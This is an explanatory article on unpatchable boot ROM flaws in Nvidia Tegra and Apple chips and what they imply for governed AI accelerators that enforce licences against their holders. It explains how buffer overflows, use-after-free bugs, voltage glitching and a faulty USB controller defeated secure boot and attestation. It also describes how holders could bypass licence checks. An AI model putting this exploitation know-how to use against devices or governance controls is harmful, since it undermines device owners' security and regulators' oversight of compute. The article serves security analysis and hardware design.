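# Unpatchable boot ROM flaws and the design of hardware roots of trust for AI chips

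## What a boot ROM does and why it cannot be changed

A boot ROM is a small block of read-only memory inside a processor chip. It holds the first instructions the processor runs at power-on. The manufacturer builds those instructions into the physical layout of the chip, so neither an attacker nor the company that wrote them can change them afterwards. Engineers also call this memory "mask ROM", after the masks that factories use to print circuits onto silicon, and Apple calls its version SecureROM.

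The boot ROM's main job is to check that the next piece of software is genuine before the processor runs it. Every later stage depends on that check, so the boot ROM is central to the chip's root of trust, the component that everything else on the chip relies on and that nothing else checks. The maker can correct the ROM itself only in a silicon revision (a new manufacturing version of the chip), so a mistake remains in chips already sold for as long as they last. Wilson and Donnelly (2026), in *Forever Days, Silicon Immutability and the Crisis of Unpatchable BootROM Vulnerabilities*, call such a flaw a "forever day", by analogy with "zero-day", a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. Known cases include a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, and checkm8, which affects Apple's A5 to A11 processors.

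AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, start up in much the same way. Several researchers have proposed making these chips enforce rules against whoever possesses them. That enforcement can be no more secure than the first code the chip runs.

### From power-on to main firmware

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, has unusually detailed public documentation of its start-up. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* divides the process into a ROM, a second stage called ROM_EXT ("ROM extension") and the chip owner's bootloader. The designers keep the ROM as simple as possible because they can never update it.

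When power arrives, hardware settings let the processor execute code from the ROM and from nowhere else. The ROM sets up a minimum of hardware and then turns to ordinary rewritable memory, where it finds ROM_EXT. This is the first mutable stage: the first code after the ROM that the maker can replace with a signed update. A signature here is a number that the maker computes from the code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly those bytes. The ROM then works through these steps:

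1. It chooses between two stored copies of ROM_EXT, preferring the one with the higher security version. If that copy fails its checks, the ROM tries the other.
2. It reads which public key the copy names and looks for that key among those the maker wrote into the chip at the factory. If it finds no match, the start-up fails.
3. It computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. The hash also covers any restriction the signer added, such as "valid only on the chip with this ID".
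4. It checks the signatures against the hash. One is a conventional elliptic-curve signature; the other, which a chip setting can switch off, is of a type designed to withstand quantum computers.
5. It marks the memory that holds ROM_EXT as executable and jumps to it.

ROM_EXT then repeats the procedure on the owner's bootloader, using the owner's public keys. The bootloader starts the main firmware, and the owner may add stages in between. If a check fails and no valid copy remains, the device does not start.

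The public keys in step 2 must be stored where an attacker can't write, and this is the first use of fuses. A fuse is a bit on the chip that can be written once and never reset. OpenTitan's fuse memory has room for eight of the maker's public keys, four for each signature type, and records whether each slot is blank, in use or revoked. If a thief steals one of the maker's private keys, the maker can mark that key invalid in chips it produces from then on without designing a new ROM, but OpenTitan acknowledges that this does not protect chips made earlier.

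Caliptra is closer to the AI case. It is an open-source root of trust, about a quarter of a square millimetre in size, that chip makers embed in data-centre processors, including GPUs. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to it. To reduce the number of fuses needed, version 2.0 of the specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry consortium that hosts the project, stores only a hash of the maker's keys in them. Each of Caliptra's quantum-resistant public keys is 2,592 bytes, while the hash is 48. The full keys are in a part of the firmware package that has no signature of its own, so the ROM hashes the list of keys in the package and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance requires the boot to fail if the two differ, as they would if an attacker substituted another key.

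After that comparison, the Caliptra ROM checks other fuses to see whether the maker has revoked the chosen key. It verifies one signature from the maker and one from the chip's owner, then checks the hashes of the next two firmware stages, the first mutable stage and the main "runtime" firmware. Finally, it checks the firmware's version, because old firmware with a known hole still has a valid signature and an attacker could otherwise reinstall it. The chip keeps a counter in fuses, and the ROM rejects any firmware whose security version number is lower than the counter. Fuses suit this purpose because the maker can burn more of them to raise the count, and nobody can restore a burned fuse to lower it. CHIPS Alliance asks for room to count to at least 64 and expects makers to use the feature sparingly. A maker that prefers to handle old versions elsewhere can turn the check off with another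 fuse.

Besides holding keys and counters, fuses can record whether secure boot is on. In Caliptra, they also store an encrypted secret unique to each chip, which matters for attestation.

### Stopping bad code and reporting what ran

Everything described so far is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it. Attestation is a different service, in which a chip provides a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it started. It builds on measured boot. According to *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find flaws in root-of-trust designs, a stage in measured boot also hashes the next stage before running it. This hash is called a measurement.

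In Caliptra the measurements become part of the chip's cryptographic identity. At power-on, dedicated hardware decrypts the chip's unique secret, derives the first identity key from it and erases the secret. The ROM then derives a new key pair for the first mutable stage from secrets descended from the erased one, the stage's hash and the chip's security state (for instance, whether debugging is open). It signs a certificate stating the hash. The first mutable stage does the same for the runtime firmware. The certificates form a chain from the manufacturer to the running code, and changing one bit in either stage produces a different key and certificate.

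A remote party who wants to know what a chip is running sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it with the certificates, and the remote party checks the chain and compares the hashes with a list of good versions. Caliptra also keeps a running record of firmware loaded since power-on, which later firmware can add to but can't erase. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip that moves from a good version, A, to a known-bad version, B, and then to another good version, C. The record still shows B after the chip has moved to C.

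Secure boot works even on a chip with no network connection, but it gives outsiders no evidence of what the chip is running. Attestation provides that evidence but doesn't block bad firmware, so someone has to read the report and act on it. An attacker who gains control of the boot ROM while it runs can defeat both. The attacker can skip the signature check and, because the ROM also takes the first measurement and can use the first signing key, can certify the hash of good firmware while running something else. Even if the hardware keeps the key itself hidden, outsiders receive a valid signature on a false statement.

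### Why the chain ends in read-only memory

Nothing checks the boot ROM because the chain of verification has to begin with code that nothing verifies when it runs. If a designer adds an earlier stage to verify the ROM's signature, that stage becomes the unverified code. A separate security chip on the circuit board has the same problem, since its own first code also runs unverified. Having the code check itself doesn't help either, because an attacker who has replaced the code has also replaced the check.

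The designer can make sure that the first boot code is still what the maker wrote. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on secure boot in computers with several processors, recounts how the industry learned to do this. Early systems ktheir first boot code in a flash memory chip on the board. The chip was supposedly write-protected, but software could often rewrite it, and researchers demonstrated many attacks that planted malicious code there. Most modern systems moved the first code into the processor itself, as boot ROM. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, now requires the first stage to be immutable and to authenticate the mutable bootloader that follows.

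The remaining assumption, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that the first code must be inherently trustworthy, "or at worst buggy but non-malicious". Read-only memory provides the non-malicious part by guaranteeing that the instructions are the original ones, but it does not guarantee that those instructions handle every input correctly. A boot ROM has to read input that an attacker may have prepared, starting with the firmware image it is about to check. If a bug lets such input steer the processor before the check finishes, the buggy code is as useful to the attacker as malicious code would be.

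### Two catalogue entries that pull in opposite directions

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to security holes. Two of its hardware entries describe opposite sides of the problem.

MITRE's *CWE-1326* covers a missing immutable root of trust. An attacker who can modify the boot code can run any code and defeat secure boot. Replacing the public key or its hash has the same effect if either is stored in rewritable flash, even when the boot code is in ROM. MITRE recommends storing the code, key and related settings in ROM or in memory that can be written only once. Its example is a chip design, deliberately flawed for a 2019 hacking contest, whose boot ROM circuit had a working write input. The fix was to remove that input.

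MITRE's *CWE-1310* covers chips whose ROM code can't be patched, which leaves the maker unable to fix a flaw in chips already in use. Its example, from the 2021 edition of the contest, is a chip with a fixed ROM, a patchable ROM and a selector to choose between them. Because of a design error, both selector positions led to the fixed ROM, so the patchable ROM could never be used.

The two entries are consistent, although one appears to rule out ROMs that can change and the other ROMs that can't. Intel engineers submitted both on the same day in April 2020, and CWE-1326 itself calls for authenticated updates to components like ROM. MITRE wants the maker, and nobody else, to be able to override faulty ROM instructions, either with signed data at the next start-up or with values burned into fuses.

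Some code must then check that a patch comes from the maker. MITRE says in a note to CWE-1310 that some of the hardware initialisation, and the signature verification that authenticates patches, will always be "not patchable". It rates both kinds of patch as only moderately effective and adds that fuse patches are limited in size and number. The regress that made the ROM necessary therefore also applies to the patch mechanism. Shrinking the unpatchable code is well worth doing, but a designer can't eliminate it. The patch mechanism also adds code and circuitry, which may contain errors, to the most sensitive part of the chip.

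Secrets built into immutable hardware are as permanent as the ROM code. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a separate catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes a line of Siemens industrial controllers whose root-of-trust chips all hold the same cryptographic material. Researchers showed that an attacker could use the chip from one controller to produce altered firmware that others in the line would accept. The owner can't replace the secret, so MITRE warns that such devices may have to be taken out of service. Caliptra limits this damage by giving each chip its own secret, so extracting one chip's secret doesn't let an attacker impersonate another chip. Per-chip secrets don't protect against a flaw in the ROM code, which is identical in every chip of the same version.

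### When the holder is the adversary

In a laptop or a cloud server, secure boot mostly protects the person who has the machine by keeping out malware and thieves. In a governed AI chip, it works against the holder, meaning whoever physically possesses the chip. A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator that enforces, or reports compliance with, a rule that someone other than the holder has set. For example, a chip might run at full speed only while it has a valid licence from a regulator, and slow down or stop when the licence runs out.

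*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this idea as offline licensing, alongside mechanisms that would report a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most concrete design. Unlike the slowed-down chip, Petrie's chip does no computation at all without a licence. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup>, about a week of work for a 1.5-gigahertz chip. After secure boot, the firmware checks that the licence names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero.

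The firmware contains both the licence check and the regulator's public key, and only the manufacturer's signature on the firmware keeps the chip's holder from replacing the key. Petrie therefore lists modified firmware, and older signed firmware that predates the licence check, as ways around the entire mechanism. He treats secure boot and the version counter as the defences. He reads Nvidia's product brief as showing that the H100 accelerator already had both, though he notes that public documentation on AI chip security is quite limited.

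A company that bought its chips lawfully and likes its regulator may never try any of this, but the rule is meant for those who might. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that commercial and strategic pressure puts high-performance chips in places with little oversight, where they could be stolen or used without authorisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and a dedicated processor to enforce such rules, and aims to resist tampering by states. If the rule comes from a treaty, the attacker could be a signatory working on its own chips, with unlimited time, no owner to hide from and no wish to install security updates. Caliptra's designers assumed a weaker attacker, since CHIPS Alliance counts non-invasive physical attacks as in scope but excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

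*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that even a state with a semiconductor laboratory can't plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, so protection only needs to make cheating cost ordinary attackers more than compliance and to leave evidence when a state tries. This is persuasive for attacks that need a laboratory session per chip, but it doesn't cover a boot ROM flaw that the chip's holder can trigger through an ordinary port or a crafted firmware image. Most of the effort goes into finding such a flaw, which happens once, and the same method then works on every chip with that ROM.

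## The Tegra X1 flaw in the Nintendo Switch

Nintendo released the Switch, a handheld games console, in 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1 as its main processor. Nintendo wanted the console to run only software it had signed, so the X1's secure boot had to resist attacks by the console's owner. In April 2018 two groups of hobbyist hackers published a flaw in the X1's boot ROM that let an owner run any code over a USB cable. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the entry in the US government's public database of known flaws, describes the flaw as a buffer overflow in recovery mode. MITRE uses it as the known exploitable case in its catalogue entry on unpatchable roots of trust.

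The X1 had most of the features a careful designer would want. It required signatures on recovery commands, kept its keys in fuses, hid them before starting any other software, and even had a way to patch the ROM, but none of this helped the consoles Nintendo had already sold.

### The coding mistake

Recovery mode is ROM code that accepts a signed program over USB when normal start-up fails. Factories use it to load a device's first software, and technicians use it to revive devices that no longer start. The mode stays available on devices that their makers have locked for sale, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018), the hacker Kate Temkin's report to Nvidia and other affected companies. Nvidia therefore required a signature on every recovery command.

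The mistake was in the ROM's USB code, which plays no part in checking signatures. A computer sends a USB device routine requests, such as one for the device's status, and each request includes the maximum amount of data the computer will accept in reply. The USB standard requires the device to send either its full answer or that maximum, whichever is shorter. The X1's ROM did this for most requests, but Temkin found three cases in which it used the computer's maximum as the length of its answer.

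A status reply is two bytes long, but the computer can ask for up to 65,535. On a faulty request, the ROM copied as many bytes as the computer had asked for into a buffer, a short stretch of working memory for outgoing messages. The copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote the memory where the processor records where to go next in its program, so an attacker who controlled the overwriting data could control what the processor did next.

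The ROM compared the two lengths only after the copy, when it decided how much to send. In the faulty cases, that comparison couldn't have helped anyway, because both lengths came from the computer. Temkin's fix was to limit the length to that of the real answer. She also found a separate error nearby that let two operations use the same buffer at once, but judged it harmless because both carried untrusted data.

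### Why the whole chip fell

Programmers often make this kind of error. Modern operating systems have several layers of defence that try to contain it, but the X1's ROM had none.

Part of the trouble was that the ROM read a complete recovery command, including the attached program, into memory before checking its signature. An attacker without any key could therefore fill a large part of the chip's memory with their own code. The signature check itself was sound, but the attacker took control before the ROM relied on its result.

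The ROM also ran without memory protection, so the processor would execute instructions from any part of its working memory, including the part that held data received over USB. It lacked stack canaries too. These are known values that a program places next to its return information and checks before using it, to detect overwrites. Temkin supposes that Nvidia left canaries out to keep the ROM simple and save scarce memory. If so, it was a poor choice, since the same ROM had room for code for two versions of USB.

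At the end of a normal start-up, the X1's ROM runs a series of lock-outs that hide the secrets in the fuses and the protected part of the ROM before handing over to the next program. The attacker's code took over before the lock-outs ran, which made the damage permanent. The group fail0verflow, which found the same flaw independently, wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* that an attacker could extract all of the device's data and secrets, including the boot ROM and every cryptographic key.

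The attacker needed physical access to the USB port and had to repeat the attack every time the device started. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) stressed that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely, even on a device connected to the internet. These limits reduced the risk for companies that used Tegra chips in their own equipment. Toradex, which sells small computer modules built around older Tegra chips, listed several possibly affected products in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) but planned no action, because the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot. The limits did not help Nintendo, because its adversary owned the console and could reach the USB port and restart the device at will, as the holder of a governed AI chip could.

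The attack was also undetectable by existing software, according to fail0verflow, because it didn't have to touch the console's built-in storage. An owner could start Linux from a memory card and later go back to Nintendo's own system.

### Disclosure in April 2018

At least three groups were working on the flaw or a very similar one in early 2018. Temkin belonged to ReSwitched, a volunteer project that wanted to run home-made software on the Switch. She reported the flaw to Nvidia and planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or sooner if anyone else did. fail0verflow had reported its findings to Google, because many Android devices contain Tegra chips, with the customary 90-day disclosure deadline, which was due to end on 25 April. Team Xecuter, a commercial group, had announced a forthcoming product for the Switch, and Temkin cited the announcement as a reason to publish promptly.

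Someone leaked the flaw two days before fail0verflow's deadline, and both volunteer groups then released their work ahead of schedule. Temkin told The Register, in *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018), that her agreement with Nvidia allowed for this. She argued that once an unpatchable exploit circulates, even in underground forums, malicious groups can develop it from scraps of information, so the public is better off knowing the details. Nvidia published its notice on 24 April and wrote that it knew of no malicious compromise of Tegra devices.

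By then, Nintendo had shipped around 15 million consoles, all with the flaw, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*.

A disclosure period normally gives a manufacturer time to send out a fix before attackers can read the details. For the Switch, it could protect only consoles that the factory had not yet finished. Publishing in April instead of June therefore did not deprive owners of existing consoles of a repair, but it gave Nintendo less time to change its production line before buyers learned which consoles to look for.

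Nvidia doesn't publish the X1's boot ROM, so the groups needed a copy before they could study it. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) recounts that several researchers independently got one by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage, which made the processor skip the step that hides the ROM. Secrecy had protected the USB error only until then, and the researchers found it quickly enough for fail0verflow to call it "so obvious".

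### A repair that worked only in the factory

The Tegra X1 allowed limited changes to its ROM through patches stored in its fuses. According to *Fuses*, a page on the Switchbrew wiki maintained by Switch reverse engineers, the ROM reads these patches early in start-up and uses them to set up a piece of hardware. When the boot processor fetches an instruction or data from a patched location, that hardware supplies the replacement.

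Nvidia and Nintendo were already using fuses to store patches. The wiki lists the patches found in the fuses of one Switch. Most also appear in other devices with the same chip, but the last four were exclusive to the Switch. So the factory had the means to correct this flaw, because the fix was small enough for a patch. For new devices, Temkin recommended one or more patches that limit the size of replies to USB requests.

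Temkin concluded that the ROM could not be updated on consoles already in customers' hands. Near the end of manufacture, the factory burns a production fuse that marks the device as finished, and from then on the chip blocks access to the fuses that configure ROM patches. She suggested telling consumers about the problem so that they could move to other devices where possible. The factory could permanently fix a console that was still on the production line when the patch was ready, but a console with the same processor that had already left the line would keep the flaw.

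Locking the patch fuses makes sense because anyone who could write to them could override the ROM's instructions, including those that check signatures. Switch owners had a strong incentive to try. But the production fuse also locked out Nvidia and Nintendo, and the X1 had no other way to let only Nvidia add a patch later.

Another Tegra flaw had consequences similar to those of the USB flaw, but Nvidia could fix it with an update because the faulty code was in rewritable memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* describes an error in Nvidia's bootloader, which loaded the next program without first checking where in memory it would go. The researcher who found the error wrote that it completely defeated secure boot on every Tegra device released until then except the Switch, which uses a different bootloader. Nvidia was slow to release the update, taking longer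 than the three months' notice the researcher had given it.

Even if Nintendo could have patched the ROM after sale, some owners wouldn't have wanted the patch. When the first repaired consoles appeared, the Switch hacker known as SciresM reminded followers not to install updates if they wanted a console they could hack. An optional patch would have missed many of the owners who planned to attack their consoles. To get them to install it, Nintendo would have had to require it for something they wanted, such as new games or online play.

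### What Nintendo and Nvidia did next

New consoles with a fix were on sale by July 2018, about eleven weeks after the leak. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) relayed SciresM's report that some retail units no longer responded to the exploit, probably because of new ROM patches. KitGuru reported that buyers in the US and Asia could not load custom firmware on new consoles, and that forum users had started collecting serial numbers to tell patched units from older ones.

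Switchbrew lists two batches of patched consoles with the original chip, which it distinguishes by their fuse values. The first batch also differs from older consoles in one setting, which makes recovery mode use the chip's newer USB controller instead of the older one. In Temkin's reconstruction of the ROM, each controller has its own set of USB routines, so this setting may have bypassed the faulty code. That would have been a simple repair, since the factory only had to burn a different value into a configuration fuse.

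The repair helped new buyers but left two gaps. The patched consoles shipped with version 4.1 of Nintendo's system software, which had a different known hole, so they were not secure until their owners installed an update. The older consoles were also still in circulation. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* repeated a forum user's estimate of nearly 20 million. It also said that updating to version 5 of the system software would protect the older consoles, which can't be right because the flaw is in code that runs before any system software.

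Nvidia's longer-term answer was a revised chip, the Tegra X1+, which Nintendo used under the codename Mariko in later consoles, including the Switch Lite and the OLED model. According to Switchbrew, the new chip always uses the newer USB controller in recovery mode, regardless of the fuse settings. A revision also lets a designer rewrite the ROM. Bittner and colleagues examined leaked ROM source code for both chips and found that Nvidia had hardened the new version against voltage attacks.

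Even so, the new ROM needed patches of its own. Switchbrew documented them in July 2024, and they make a useful list of what goes wrong in a ROM whose designers already know that attackers are interested:

- One patch neutralises a function that the ROM called with the wrong arguments while loading keys. Nvidia could simply disable the function because the new hardware already kept the keys unreadable.
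- Another makes up for a manufacturing slip. On some units the factory had not burned a fuse that the ROM checks, so the patch makes the ROM behave as though it had.
- A third stops memory copies from landing on the area that holds return information, which is where the X1's overflow did its damage.
- A pair of patches places a known value in memory before the ROM checks a recovery message and inspects the value afterwards. The wiki's contributors presume that this is meant to catch attackers who use an electrical fault to skip the check.

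Nvidia has not explained the patches, so reverse engineers have had to infer their purposes. But the programming error and the unburned fuse are ordinary mistakes, and Nvidia could correct both without revising the silicon again because the new chip kept its patch fuses.

Nintendo enforced its rules on consoles already sold mainly through its online service. Game Developer (2018) reported that Nintendo permanently banned consoles with pirated software from its network. A ban can be enforced even though nobody can repair the console's hardware, and it matters to owners because many Switch games depend on online play. However, it has no effect on a console that stays offline. Bans also did not keep out every cheater. KitGuru reported hackers in online games such as *Splatoon 2* in the summer of 2018, when Team Xecuter's product, SX OS, had already made piracy practical.

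The same split would apply to a governed AI chip. If the chip had a known ROM flaw, a regulator could refuse it new licences or a cloud provider could refuse its connections, which would hurt a holder who needs either. Neither measure would affect a holder who can bypass the licence check and train models on an isolated network.

In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged three men whom it linked to Team Xecuter, and in 2022 a federal court in Seattle sentenced one of them, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. Prosecution can make it legally risky to sell products that exploit a ROM flaw. But the free code from Temkin and fail0verflow was already public, and the charges came too late to affect the first years of piracy.

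### The Tegra X2

Nvidia introduced the Tegra X2, the successor to the X1, in January 2016. Tesla has used it in driver-assistance computers, and Mercedes and Hyundai have used it in infotainment systems. Temkin believed that the X2 did not have the USB flaw, but two later pieces of work found other ways to get past its boot ROM's protections.

Following the voltage attacks on the X1, Bittner and colleagues used an Nvidia development kit to test whether its successor, the X2, had the same weakness. In the X2's ROM they found a hidden loader that Nvidia uses to test chips. Fuses disable the loader in shipped chips, but its code is still there and will run any program it receives without checking a signature. By disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment, the researchers made the processor evaluate the fuse check incorrectly and start the loader, which let them run their own code with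 the highest privileges.

The attack required physical access and some careful soldering on the circuit board, but only cheap and widely available equipment. The first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. After the researchers narrowed down the timing, they could repeat it in less than ten seconds, usually in under two. They pointed out that an attacker could make the change permanent with a small implant that repeats the fault at every start-up, as Team Xecuter had already shown on the Switch.

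The lock-outs failed here in much the same way as on the X1. The test loader's path through the ROM never turned off access to the chip's decryption keys, so the researchers could read them. With those keys and a copy of the ROM, they decrypted the first mutable stage, which Nvidia ships encrypted. They also found signs that the ROM contains up to 63 more keys, one for each device maker that uses Nvidia's scheme for protecting secrets in an untrusted factory. Nvidia can't change these keys after production. Their location in the ROM suggests that every X2 has the same set, in which case opening one chip would expose the keys for all the others.

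Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were susceptible. It told the researchers that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The leaked X1+ source partly supports this. Bittner and colleagues saw most of the standard software defences there, but no similar effort in the X2. A firmware update offered little protection for X2 devices already in use, because the attack happens before any firmware loads. Nvidia instead suggested physical obstacles, such as heat-resistant epoxy over the sensitive parts of the board and metal shielding that an attacker can't remove. Bittner and colleagues doubted that these would stop an attacker targeting a single device, who could move the processor to a board of their own design.

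Attackers still had to solder every device, which gave defenders some reassurance. Security researcher Elise Amber Katze removed most of that reassurance with *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, presented in December 2025 at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Katze used a voltage or similar fault to extract the boot ROM from one X2 development kit, read the code, and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode that affects every X2. The flaw was hard to exploit because it initially gave access only to the USB controller's view of memory. Katze eventually ran code at the highest privilege level and showed that the attack also works on Tesla's Autopilot hardware.

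The attacks on the X1 and X2 therefore followed the same steps. Researchers opened a chip with laboratory methods, copied the ROM, and found an error they could exploit over USB on other chips of the same type.

Katze's reason for the work could also apply to licensed AI chips. The Magic Leap One, the mixed-reality headset Katze targeted, must contact the manufacturer's activation servers before it will work. Magic Leap shut those servers down in 2024, which left working headsets close to useless, and Katze objected to turning them into electronic waste. An AI chip that stops when its licence runs out would put its holder in a similar position if the licensor closed or refused to renew. Some people would then look for a flaw in the ROM without any interest in breaking the rule that the licence enforced.

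The X2 has fuse-based ROM patches like its predecessor, but they are unlikely to help. Katze found the X2's flaw almost ten years after the chip's launch, and Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026), a press report on the talk, notes that the chip is no longer in production, so there are no new units to patch. Nintendo was still making the Switch when the X1's flaw was found, so it could at least protect later buyers.

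## Apple's checkm8 and usbliter8 flaws

Apple has a longer record of boot ROM failures than Nvidia, because it puts a new ROM in each generation of its processors and hackers have attacked them since the first iPhones. In September 2019 the hacker axi0mX published checkm8, which lets anyone who can plug a cable into the device run their own code in the SecureROM of Apple's A5 to A11 processors. In June 2026 the research group Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which does the same on the A12 and A13. Together, the two flaws affect nine consecutive generations of Apple's main processor.

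Both flaws are in the USB part of Apple's recovery mode, Device Firmware Update (DFU), much as the Tegra X1's flaw was in the USB part of Nvidia's recovery mode. But most of the affected iPhones also had a second root of trust, the Secure Enclave, with its own boot ROM and secrets, so control of the main ROM did not give an attacker those secrets.

### checkm8: writing to memory the ROM had released

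When the ROM enters DFU mode, it sets aside a buffer for incoming data. When a transfer begins, the USB code saves the buffer's address in a variable to know where to put the data. When the ROM leaves DFU mode, it releases the buffer so that other parts of the program can reuse the memory. According to *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates* (Todesco, 2019), the mistake was that the ROM never cleared the variable.

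This error is a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Here the memory was the USB data buffer. If a transfer broke off partway and the ROM left DFU mode and re-entered it, the ROM still had the buffer's old address. It then wrote any further data to the released memory, which might by then hold something else, including records that tell the processor which function to run next. Clearing one variable when leaving DFU mode would have prevented this.

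On most of the affected chips, the error did nothing by itself. Todesco explains that the ROM used memory so predictably that the new buffer always landed where the old one had been, so the stale address was still correct and nothing crashed. An attacker needed a second error to change the memory layout. The ROM sometimes failed to release small pieces of memory when it shut down its USB code, and these leftovers could push the new buffer to a different place. Such a small leak hardly matters in a program that runs for a fraction of a second, so a tester who found it might reasonably have given it a low priority. According to iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*, axi0mX told Ars Technica that checkm8 relied on several bugs, some of them not serious by themselves.

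As on the X1, the attacker took control before the signature check mattered. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion list the flaw as CVE-2019-8900 in their note for the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security flaws. It affects iPhones from the 4S to the X and some models of iPad, Apple Watch, iPod Touch and Apple TV. The three knew of no practical solution, and the only sure protection was to replace the device with one that had a newer processor.

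An attacker who controls the ROM can start any version of iOS, including old versions that Apple no longer approves, or a different operating system. *Tethered jailbreaks are back*, an analysis that the security company Trail of Bits published on the day of the release, adds that the attacker can switch on the processor's debugging features and use the chip's encryption hardware to decrypt firmware that Apple ships encrypted. Every chip of the same model shares the group key for that firmware, so decrypting it on one phone reveals it for all of them.

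However, the exploit works only in the device's temporary memory, so after a restart the phone runs Apple's software again and the attacker has to connect a cable and repeat the process. This makes checkm8 a poor tool for spying on strangers. In an interview with Ars Technica that Zeus News reproduces, axi0mX said most attackers would rather send a victim to a malicious web page than get physical access to the phone. The need for physical access matters less to owners who want to run unapproved software, since they already have the phone and a cable. Trail of Bits also warned that nobody can tell afterwards whether someone has used checkm8 on a phone, except from side effects of what they did next.

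### How Apple's own fix revealed the flaw

axi0mX did not find the error by studying the ROM. Apple's main bootloader, iBoot, is the updatable program that the ROM starts, and the two are closely related. SecureROM is, in Todesco's description, a stripped-down version of iBoot. amarioguy (2025), in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser*, dates the arrangement to the second-generation iPod Touch and notes that the same code validates each step of the secure boot chain.

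In the summer of 2018, Apple released test versions of iOS 12 that fixed a use-after-free in iBoot's USB code. axi0mX compared the old and new code, a routine practice among security researchers called patch diffing, and realised that the ROM must contain the same flaw. The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019) quotes axi0mX as saying that the patch was easy to find, that many researchers must have seen it, and that at least a couple of others had probably exploited the flaw. One of them came forward the same day. A technical analysis on Habr, a Russian website for programmers, reports that littlelailo published his own description of the flaw, which he had found that March.

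So for more than a year before the public learned of the flaw, anyone who compared the two versions could have seen it. Trail of Bits thought it would not be surprising if Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, had already used it.

If Apple had left the error in iBoot, it would have knowingly shipped a fault it could repair. But fixing it showed attentive researchers where to look in the boot ROM, which Apple could not patch. Apple could have tried to hide the fix among other changes, but attackers are good at finding such fixes, so this would probably have delayed them only briefly.

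The alternative, writing the ROM and the bootloader separately, also has drawbacks. Two programs need twice as much review, and shared code gets far more use and testing in iBoot than it would in a ROM alone. With shared code, the same flaw can have different consequences in the ROM and in iBoot because, as Zero Day Engineering's *iBoot Address Space* explains, the two have different memory layouts. A fix for what looks like a minor bug in the bootloader may therefore reveal a serious one in the ROM. A company that shares code in this way has to assume that each fix to the shared code publicly reveals information about its ROM, and find out what the same bug does there before releasing the update.

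The A12, which Apple first sold in 2018, is not vulnerable to checkm8. axi0mX thought Apple had fixed some of the necessary bugs in newer chips, but he knew only that he couldn't get the exploit to work on them. A ROM has to be final before the factory makes the chip, so Apple probably changed this code before the iOS 12 betas came out.

When checkm8 appeared, Apple was still selling the iPhone 8 and had just launched an entry-level iPad with the A10, both of which used older, vulnerable chips. Trail of Bits thought Apple was unlikely to release corrected versions, because it would have to pay for new manufacturing masks and had not done so for the iPhone 4 after a ROM flaw in 2010. Nintendo, by contrast, could protect new consoles by burning different fuses in the factory.

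### usbliter8: a hardware fault and a filter that was switched off

Paradigm Shift published usbliter8 on 18 June 2026, after coordinating the release with Apple. The Hacker News (2026) reports that usbliter8 gives an attacker control of the SecureROM in under two seconds on a device in DFU mode. It affects the A12 and A13 chips, as well as the S4 and S5 chips used in Apple Watches.

checkm8 came from an error in Apple's code, but usbliter8 starts with a fault in hardware. The USB controller is a circuit that receives data from the cable, and the one in these chips is a bought-in design. It writes what it receives straight into memory without involving the processor, which engineers call direct memory access. To do so, it keeps a record of the address where the next piece of data should go.

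Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* quotes Paradigm Shift's explanation of the error. After each packet, the controller moves its write address forward by the amount of data that arrived. To return to the start of the buffer, it moves the address back by a fixed amount, which is correct only if every packet has the standard size. The controller also accepts shorter packets, and after these it moves the address back further than it had moved forward. The address then falls below the start of the buffer, and the controller overwrites other parts of memory.

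Short packets of this kind break the USB standard. According to Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), an ordinary USB controller can't send them, so an attacker needs special hardware. Ordinary test equipment can't send them either, so Apple's engineers could have connected the A12 to many computers without seeing the fault.

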